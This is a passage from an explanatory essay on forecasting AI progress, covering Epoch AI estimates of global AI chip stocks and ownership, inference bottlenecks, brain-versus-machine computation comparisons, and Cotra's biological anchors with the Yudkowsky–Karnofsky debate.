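| 2024 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 4.2-fold |
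| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 136 | 2.6-fold |

The growth figure for 2024 is somewhat too high, because the database covers Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from that year.

If S is the total at the start of a year and F is the amount sold during the year, the total grows by a factor of 1 + F/S. F was about 3.2 times S in 2024 and twice S in 2025, and is projected to be 1.7 times S in 2026. As long as sales grow 2.5-fold a year, this ratio falls towards 1.5, because recent sales make up more and more of the total. The total then also grows 2.5-fold a year.

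A forecaster extending the trend should therefore use a doubling time closer to nine months than to seven. Over ten doublings, the two differ by 20 months.

The total also reacts late to changes in sales. If quarterly sales had stayed at their late-2025 level of about 4 million H100-equivalents throughout 2026, the total would still have grown 1.8-fold that year. Quarterly sales therefore show a slowdown earlier. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

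### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most AI chips belong to a few American companies that run very large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. An article on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the next four companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. According to Epoch AI, the five companies together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

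Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total AI computing power.

The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference combined:

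| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better supported, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because Google and Meta also use AI chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

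The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38 percent of the world's running capacity if chips took three months to install, and about half if they took six. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half. Smaller AI companies used some of the rest, as did people running freely available models or systems for images, biology and robotics.

A developer can train only on chips it controls, so the compute-doubling argument depends on whose chips are counted. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a twelfth of all the AI computing power sold so far, so a forecast that counts only OpenAI's chips starts about 3.5 doublings behind one that counts every chip in the world. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. The gap has been narrowing, but a single company cannot outgrow the world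 total forever.

The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI lists at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. That is about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is within AI Impacts' range for the combined computing power of all the world's computers in 2015. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and Meta's Prometheus were due to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents each in the autumn of 2026.

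The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the largest site was Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

### Why top speed is misleading

H100-equivalents measure how much computing chips could do if they never had to wait for data. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting, especially during inference.

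*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example. Suppose a model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte. Producing one word or part of a word takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.2 trillion operations. Twenty H100s can do this in less than a tenth of a millisecond. But they also have to fetch every parameter from memory, which takes about 27 milliseconds at 60 trillion bytes per second. The chips spend less than 1 percent of the time calculating.

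Companies reduce this waste by answering many users at once. The chips fetch each parameter once and use it for every user in the group, so they do far more calculation for the same amount of fetching. This works less well for long tasks, because the chips must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, and that record grows as the task goes on. Models that reason at length before answering make the problem worse. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a new chip, reports that such models need much faster memory and use existing systems less fully.

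Links between chips cause delays too. A large model has to run on many chips, which must exchange results before they can continue. Jung (2025) argues in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* that in large systems this exchange often takes up most of the running time. Jung works for Panmnesia, which develops technology for linking chips, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but other engineers describe it too.

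Training makes better use of chips, though it still falls well short of their top speed. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked how fast H100s could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The chips reached 34 percent of their top speed in January 2024 and 54 percent by December, entirely because of better software. The same chips were doing over 1.5 times as much work, but their number of H100-equivalents had not changed.

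A rating in H100-equivalents can also miss improvements in hardware. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that are linked closely enough to work almost as one machine. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by SemiAnalysis, compares two versions of these racks. The newer version was rated up to 1.5 times as fast and cost 1.2 times as much per hour, so it should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. In the best case SemiAnalysis measured, it did 2.31 times as much. The newer chips had more memory, which let engineers arrange the model across the rack in a way that would not fit on the older version.

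### Capacity for running agents

These problems matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. Coding agents may take hundreds of steps and often have to keep track of about a novel's worth of text. A computer system with a high top speed can therefore still run agents poorly.

In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced a measure that takes this into account, the Inference Performance Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. Li combined it with the chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. At those rates, capacity for agents was doubling about every five and a half months, and raw computing power every nearly nine months.

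Other evidence points to faster growth in what chips can do in practice. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory speed of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, reaching 70 million trillion bytes per second. NVIDIA reports that its newest Blackwell racks can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt of electricity as the H200, a chip from its earlier Hopper generation. This figure is NVIDIA's own best case, for one model at one required speed, but the test came from an independent firm, Artificial Analysis, which also found Blackwell far ahead of Hopper.

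Part of this growth may be hard to repeat. Linking 72 chips in a rack brought a large gain over earlier eight-chip servers, but once most chips are in such racks, further gains will have to come from other improvements. The index measures only how well hardware runs finished models, so capacity for training new ones may have grown at a different rate.

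## Counting the doublings between machines and brains

With an estimate of the brain's computing power and a count of the world's AI chips, anyone can do the sum at the centre of the argument. It has two steps, with the target and the present amount both in FLOP/s:

doublings needed = log2(target ÷ present)

waiting time = doublings needed × doubling time

For example, a thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, which take seven and a half years at nine months each. If the number of doublings is negative, machines have already passed the target.

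People who agree on every estimate can still disagree about whether machines have caught up with brains, because the result depends heavily on which brains and machines they compare. Some compare one brain with one machine that an ordinary buyer can afford. Others compare one brain with the largest data centre, or all human brains with all AI chips. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a single H100 matches it and the largest data centre is 20 doublings ahead. On the same assumption, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were almost nine doublings behind all human brains.

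### One brain and one affordable machine

The price of a single machine matters most for predicting when machines will be cheaper than workers. Moravec argued in 1998 that nobody would have a financial reason to build human-like machines until they were cheaper than people, and he set the price of a machine's brain at roughly $1,000. He forecast that cheap machines would have enough speed and memory in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach his figure for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030.

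By his numbers, machines could still reach his target within a few decades if growth slowed. By 1998 an individual AI program could use about 5 × 10^8 instructions per second, 17.6 doublings short of the target. The gap would close by 2016 at the late-1990s pace of one doubling a year, in 2024 at 18 months per doubling, and in 2033 at two years per doubling.

On speed, the forecast came true early. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and can do about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is about 10^14 FLOP/s for each $1,000, not counting the rest of the computer. However, the card reaches this speed only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. Moravec was forecasting the speed of general-purpose computers, and the main processor in a home computer is still much slower than 10^14 FLOP/s. He knew the difference could be large,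 as with Deep Blue, which was about 3,000 times as fast at chess as at general-purpose calculation. The difference matters less for the graphics card than it did for Deep Blue, because neural networks can do much more than play chess.

The forecast is far from coming true for memory. Moravec guessed that the brain stores 10^14 bytes, one for each synapse. The RTX 4090 has 2.4 × 10^10 bytes, about 1/4,000 as many. Data-centre machines are also short of memory relative to their speed. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 1.34 × 10^13 bytes of fast memory and can do about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That equals the speed of 180 brains (at 10^15 FLOP/s each) but only about an eighth of one brain's memory. However, a program as capable as a person might need much less memory than Moravec guessed.

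The price forecast also looks less accurate with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s than with Moravec's own figure. In 2022, $1,000 bought about a tenth of that much computing power. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, or doubled in cost-effectiveness every 2.6 years. If gaming cards improve at the same rate, $1,000 will buy 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2031. Moravec's forecast of cheap computing was therefore right or only a few years off, which is good for a forecast made more than two decades ahead.

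### One brain and the largest data centre

Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for a human mind within about ten years. IBM's Roadrunner did reach 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. But he thought nobody would use such a machine for AI, because there was no reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on one artificial human when millions of real ones were available.

Companies have since spent billions of dollars on single AI sites, because a system trained once can serve millions of customers. In the same essay, Moravec predicted that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would learn from huge sets of examples, and that every robot would then receive a finished copy. He underestimated how powerful the factory computers would be. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million times the computing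 power of one H100.

Colossus 2 runs at 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which equals 1.1 million brains if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s. If a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 equals roughly one brain, and Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that a brain needs more than that. So on almost any estimate he took seriously, at least one company can run as many operations per second as a human brain requires.

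The computing power of the largest site may grow more slowly than it has recently. Epoch AI expects it to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. That would be 1.75 doublings in the 18 months after July 2026, or one every ten months, compared with one every seven months recently. This forecast covers only sites that Epoch AI already knows about. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that builders can turn empty land into a working site in under two years, so a project that has barely begun could still become the largest.

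### Enough hardware, but no human-level AI

If the brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP/s, then by 2023 anyone with tens of thousands of dollars could buy that much in a single H100 chip. Human-level AI did not suddenly arrive with the chip. AI systems kept improving from one model to the next, and most of the important ones needed thousands of chips.

This is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, which was of how much computing power would be enough given the right software. If his estimate is about right, this also shows that hardware alone is not sufficient. If a brain instead needs 10^21 FLOP/s, one H100 is 20 doublings short, so there was no reason to expect it to think like a person.

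One way to tell slow hardware from missing software is to run the program slowly, which a computer can do if it has enough memory. Moravec gives the example of a robotics program that finds objects in a cluttered bin. He thought a robot would need about 10^10 instructions per second to do this at a useful speed, but programs had already done it in an hour or so on computers a thousand times slower. The software therefore already existed, and the faster computer would do the same work in about four seconds.

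Suppose a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s. With the right program and enough memory, hardware as fast as one H100 could do an hour of human thinking in about four days. That would be too slow for conversation but fast enough for a demonstration, and nobody gave one in 2023. Even on that higher estimate, then, developers lacked the program as well as the speed. McCarthy made the same point about computer vision in 1976. Finding the program may have required much more computing power, however.

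Whether brain-scale hardware is necessary is a separate question. Moravec's best evidence that it is necessary is that harder visual tasks became possible as computers got faster. Programs could track a white line at 10^6 instructions per second, follow complex grey patches at 10^7 and follow roads at 10^8. Similarly, programs that read printed text at about 10^7 instructions per second relied on descriptions of letter shapes written by people. Past 10^8, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

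This record covers only the programs people have written, and better ones might have needed less computing power. McCarthy thought so, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming chip. So even if today's methods need hardware near the brain's level, other methods might not.

### All human brains and all AI chips

The third comparison is between the total computing power of AI chips and that of all human brains. There are about 8.2 billion people, so at 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains total 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

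1. The ratio is 8.2 × 10^24 ÷ 2 × 10^22 = 410.
2. The number of doublings is log2(410) = 8.7.
3. At seven months per doubling, the wait is 61 months, or 5.1 years. At nine months, it is 78 months, or 6.5 years.

The two totals would therefore be equal in early 2031 or in the middle of 2032. Excluding chips that buyers had not yet installed raises the count from 8.7 to 9.0 doublings.

If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it will reach about 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2026. The ratio will then fall to 158, or 7.3 doublings, which would take 4.3 years at seven months per doubling and 5.5 years at nine.

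The next table repeats the sum for other estimates of the brain. The waits in years start from the end of 2025.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Doublings from end of 2025 | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 9 months each | Doublings from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.0 | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 |
| 10^15 | 8.7 | 5.1 years | 6.5 years | 7.3 |
| 10^17 | 15.3 | 8.9 years | 11.5 years | 13.9 |
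| 10^21 | 28.6 | 16.7 years | 21.5 years | 27.2 |

If the true figure for the brain is ten times as high as estimated, matching it takes log2(10) = 3.3 more doublings. That adds 23 months at the faster rate and 30 months at the slower one, whatever the original estimate was, so the argument can work even with a poor estimate of the brain. Carlsmith's main range, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of 10,000, but at nine months per doubling this is a difference of only ten years.

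The rows are not equally likely, since Carlsmith thought 10^15 would probably be enough and gave little weight to anything above 10^21.

Counting memory instead of speed changes the result much more than moving from 10^15 to 10^17 does. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025. Together they had roughly 8 × 10^17 bytes of fast memory and supplied about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the other chips had memory in the same proportion, the world total was about 2 × 10^18 bytes. At Moravec's 10^14 bytes per brain, that is enough to match 20,000 brains, compared with 20 million when counting speed. Matching all human brains would take 18.6 doublings of memory, or 14 years at nine months each.

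### Whether the doublings can stay this short

All these waits assume a constant doubling time. Moravec had good reason to trust a steady trend, since engineers had repeatedly predicted the end of progress in chips and been wrong. In the mid-1970s they warned that the details on a chip, at about 3 micrometres, were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light that printed them. Similar warnings about heat, leaking signals and billion-dollar factories appeared in 1996. Each time, laboratories already had solutions.

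Moravec was extrapolating how much computing a fixed sum of money could buy, but the recent growth in AI computing power comes largely from companies spending more. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective and sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, spending has to grow 1.9-fold a year.

That cannot last long in an economy of ordinary size. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it has to grow 1.9-fold a year from there, it will reach about $27 trillion in 2031, nearly a quarter of current world output. Investment may not need to grow that fast. In 2025, newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold while the largest cloud companies increased their investment by only 70 percent, so each dollar seemed to buy about 1.6 times as much as the year before. If that continued,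 investment would need to reach only about $10 trillion in 2031. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that the growth of computing power is not sustainable unless AI changes the economy dramatically.

Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies invested $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly on a trend that leads to $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. However, they are running out of their own cash to invest. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. A later Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion still found that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

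Electricity may become a limit sooner. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts and held about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, enough machines to match all human brains would need about 9,000 gigawatts. The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. The brains themselves use about 160 gigawatts, at 20 watts each.

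Chips are becoming more efficient, which reduces this figure a great deal. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its electrical capacity every ten, so computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that continues until the middle of 2032, equality will need about 900 gigawatts, a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

Current forecasts for electricity are far below that. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects power demand from AI data centres to double by 2030 and finds that supply is barely keeping up. If power doubles in four years and efficiency keeps improving at its current rate, computing power grows about eightfold, or one doubling every 16 months instead of every nine.

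The forecast may be too low, because AI companies plan to grow much faster. OpenAI expects its own capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would be about six times its capacity at the end of 2025, which means growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. These plans can slip, though, and a site adds no capacity without a grid connection.

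The supply of chips is also tight. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. It also estimates that the number of words the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number users wanted was growing roughly tenfold, though the demand figures are very uncertain. Manufacturers can still increase output quickly. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were also faster, Epoch AI found that the total computing power shipped doubled.

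Leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI uses an example to show why this can't continue indefinitely. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total.

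The next table shows how much a slowdown would delay the date when all AI chips together match the computing power of all human brains, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and starting from the projected stock of chips at the end of 2026.

| Growth after 2026 | Wait | Date of equality |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 7 months | 4.3 years | Spring 2031 |
| A doubling every 9 months | 5.5 years | Mid-2032 |
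| First doubling takes 9 months, each later one 10 percent longer than the last | 7.6 years | Mid-2034 |
| A doubling every 16 months, as the electricity forecast implies | 9.6 years | Mid-2036 |
| First doubling takes 9 months, each later one 20 percent longer than the last | 10.5 years | Mid-2037 |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level and chips improve 30 percent a year | 15.5 years | Mid-2042 |

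In the last case, computing power keeps growing for years after companies stop increasing their spending, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock. The calculation does not subtract worn-out chips. If companies scrapped every chip after five years, equality would come about a year later.

A slowdown lengthens the wait more when the brain estimate is high. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before, the wait grows by only two years at an estimate of 10^15. At 10^17 it grows from about 10 years to 21, and at 10^21 from 20 years to 93. The argument therefore holds despite large errors in the brain estimate only as long as the doublings stay short.

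### What equal totals would mean

Comparing the total computing power of all chips with that of all brains is more useful for estimating how much work machines could do once the software exists than for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. One system could reach human level long before the totals are equal, or chips could pass the brain total without any such system existing.

All of humanity may be the wrong group to count for that purpose. The world has about 30 million software engineers, with estimates ranging from 20 to 50 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains total 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. AI chips passed that level around mid-2026, but this went unnoticed because its only immediate effect was to change a ratio.

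People also spend much of their lives asleep or at leisure, while chips can run all day. Suppose half of all people work, for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Work then uses about an eighth of all human thinking, so machines would match it three doublings earlier. But chips don't reach their top speed in practice. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, chips reached about 65 percent of their top speed on tasks limited by calculation, and only about 30 percent of their top memory speed on tasks limited by memory.

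A total in FLOP/s is also a poor guide to how many separate workers the machines could replace. By the brain comparison, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 equal about 8 million people. Epoch AI estimated how much text those chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, if each user received at least 35 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. For short requests, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second, enough for about 570 million users at once. For agents that had to keep track of a very long text, they could produce only 500 million tokens per second, enough for about 14 million users.

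None of these numbers measures the true size of the machine workforce. Thirty-five tokens per second is roughly ten times as fast as a person speaks, so one copy could do a lot of routine writing. But if a program cannot do a task, a million copies of it cannot do it either. Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people know different things and can correct one another.

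The totals also leave out the advantage machines get from being copied. Moravec pointed out that each animal has to learn for itself, while every copy of a program is "born" fully educated. A country that wants another million engineers has to wait for people to grow up and study. If, at the end of 2026, developers finished a program that needed 10^15 FLOP/s to match a good engineer, the world's AI chips would be fast enough at arithmetic to run about 52 million copies, though they might not have enough memory.

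## Training and software: what the hardware comparison leaves out

Developers have to train a human-level program before anyone can run 52 million copies of it, but Moravec counted doublings only up to the machine that would run the finished program. A forecast that relies on today's methods also has to include the compute needed for training and how quickly better software reduces it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

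The best-known estimate of the compute needed for training comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's study of the brain. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would probably have to come close to human-level AI but need not meet the full definition.

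Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute developers would need to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. Find the year in which a developer can afford enough.

For the first step, Cotra made six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation in a human lifetime. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP.

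Cotra thought training an AI would take much more computation than the lifetime estimate. GPT-3 learned from about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and babies start with abilities that evolution gave them. She also cited a rough comparison in which human inventions cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the lifetime estimate by about 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP.

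Cotra then raised her estimate again, using an argument about investors much like Christiano's. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. If a somewhat larger run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for one already. She therefore ruled out totals below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10^23 and 10^27, which moved her median to about 10^28.

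Her highest anchor is the computation in all animal brains since neurons first evolved, about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that the average animal was as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. By this count, AlphaStar's training used as much computation as all animal brains performed in a hundredth of a second.

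For the other four anchors, Cotra imagined a model about as powerful as a brain and calculated the cost of training it:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the model's computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra used 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. D is the number of training examples. She assumed that a model with P parameters needs roughly 1,700 × P^0.8 of them, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

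H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change in a model's behaviour helped. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

One of her examples is a model that can master a new video game in an hour. She supposed it would need a tenth of the computing power of a mouse brain to run, or 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. At her usual ratio it would have about 3 × 10^9 parameters, so it would need about 7 × 10^10 training examples. Each example lasts an hour, or 3,600 seconds, so training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. That would have cost $200 million in 2020.

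The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, because evolution searched through sets of instructions for growing a brain rather than through all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but she thought the genome might indicate how much of a model's training needs long horizons.

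The table gives her medians for the methods of 2020, and the chance she gave each anchor of being the right guide.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning costs about 10,000 times a person's first 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples last from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters match the bytes in the genome, and examples last years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
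| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples typically last about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough.

### From a training cost to a date

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes the rest of the calculation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to be $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

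The medium-horizon anchor puts the training requirement at 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP that year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, and the price of compute falls at the same rate, then by 2045 developers would need 2.9 × 10^31 FLOP and a dollar would buy 10^20. The training run would cost about $290 billion. A developer could afford that, since one percent of American output would be about $440 billion by then if the economy grew 3 percent a year. In 2040 the run would still have cost $4.6 trillion, about 25 times what Cotra expected anyone to spend.

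Combining all the anchors, Cotra got a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and nearly 80 percent by 2100. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander changed most of her weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset others.

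### The lifetime anchor and real training runs

Developers have already passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. The largest known training runs have since used hundreds of times the lifetime figure. SpaceX's Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 minutes at top speed, and more than 3 × 10^27 in three months at 40 percent of top speed.

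PaLM was far from human-level AI, so if 10^15 FLOP/s is about right for the brain, the training methods of 2022 were much less efficient than a child's learning. That refutes the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which an AI needs no more compute than a person uses while growing up, but not Byrnes's view that a better algorithm could learn that efficiently, since people evidently do.

The test also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime of computation comes to 10^26 FLOP, which only the largest runs have exceeded. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it comes to 10^30 FLOP, far beyond any known run. Cotra's adjusted medians of 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP are also above the largest known runs.

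Cotra described how an AI might succeed with training compute near the lifetime anchor. The model would be much smaller than she otherwise assumed, running on perhaps 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, and would learn from examples only a few seconds long. She thought this unlikely, but language models have followed a similar route. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters performs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each word it reads. At a person's reading speed of four words a second, that is about 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of what she assumed for her brain-sized models.

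Cotra pointed out that the lifetime anchor also conflicts with gradual progress. If a training run only slightly larger than those of 2020 had produced transformative AI, annual economic growth could have jumped directly from 3 percent to 30 percent.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method of basing AGI timelines on biology, calling it "The Trick That Never Works" in the subtitle of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote most of the essay as an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

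Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and computers use energy differently. He argued that AI systems will also "consume computations in a very different way from brains". He thought comparing computation seems more sensible than comparing energy only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

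He thinks human-level AI will arrive when people have enough hardware to build it. Forecasters can graph how much hardware people have, but not how much they need, which falls as researchers learn more. Biology supplies one data point, the amount evolution needed, but evolution worked very differently from a team of engineers.

The energy comparison is slightly overstated. Developers have repeatedly improved AI systems by using more compute to train them, but running a program on a less efficient chip uses more energy without making the program smarter. Computation is therefore more informative than energy, even if the brain's total computation is a poor guide to how much an AI needs.

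Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past and found two of its implications unbelievable. If better methods halve the compute needed for a task only every two or three years, researchers should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using methods from before 2017 and only about twice the compute. They should also be able to build a program that plays Go at a professional level using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

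In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky defended the anchors as a way to set rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build it by the brute-force training that Cotra described, but argued that once they can afford that method, they can also afford any cheaper one. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

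Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He argued that a compute-heavy method sets a limit only if it would work, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that something close to existing methods probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further invention. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040.

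Karnofsky has so far been closer to the truth about deep learning. Developers have gone well beyond GPT-4 with large neural networks, although they have also changed how they train these networks. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date looked too late. He had argued that people facing a thirty-year wait would look for something faster, and they found it mostly by improving existing methods.

### Animals and machines on one scale

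Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, agreed with Yudkowsky that many of Cotra's anchors had little basis in engineering. But he thought training compute explained intelligence very well. In 2022 he ranked eight brains or parts of brains and nine AI systems by the total computation each had used in learning. He calculated an animal's total by multiplying its brain's operations per second by the time it spends learning. The table shows a selection.

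| Animal or AI system | Operations used in learning |
|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 10^11 |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell found that systems trained with more compute were generally more capable and could do a wider range of things. He argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, except that it is larger and develops over a longer childhood. Like AI Impacts, he credits much of human success to language. He expected AI to match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 percent.

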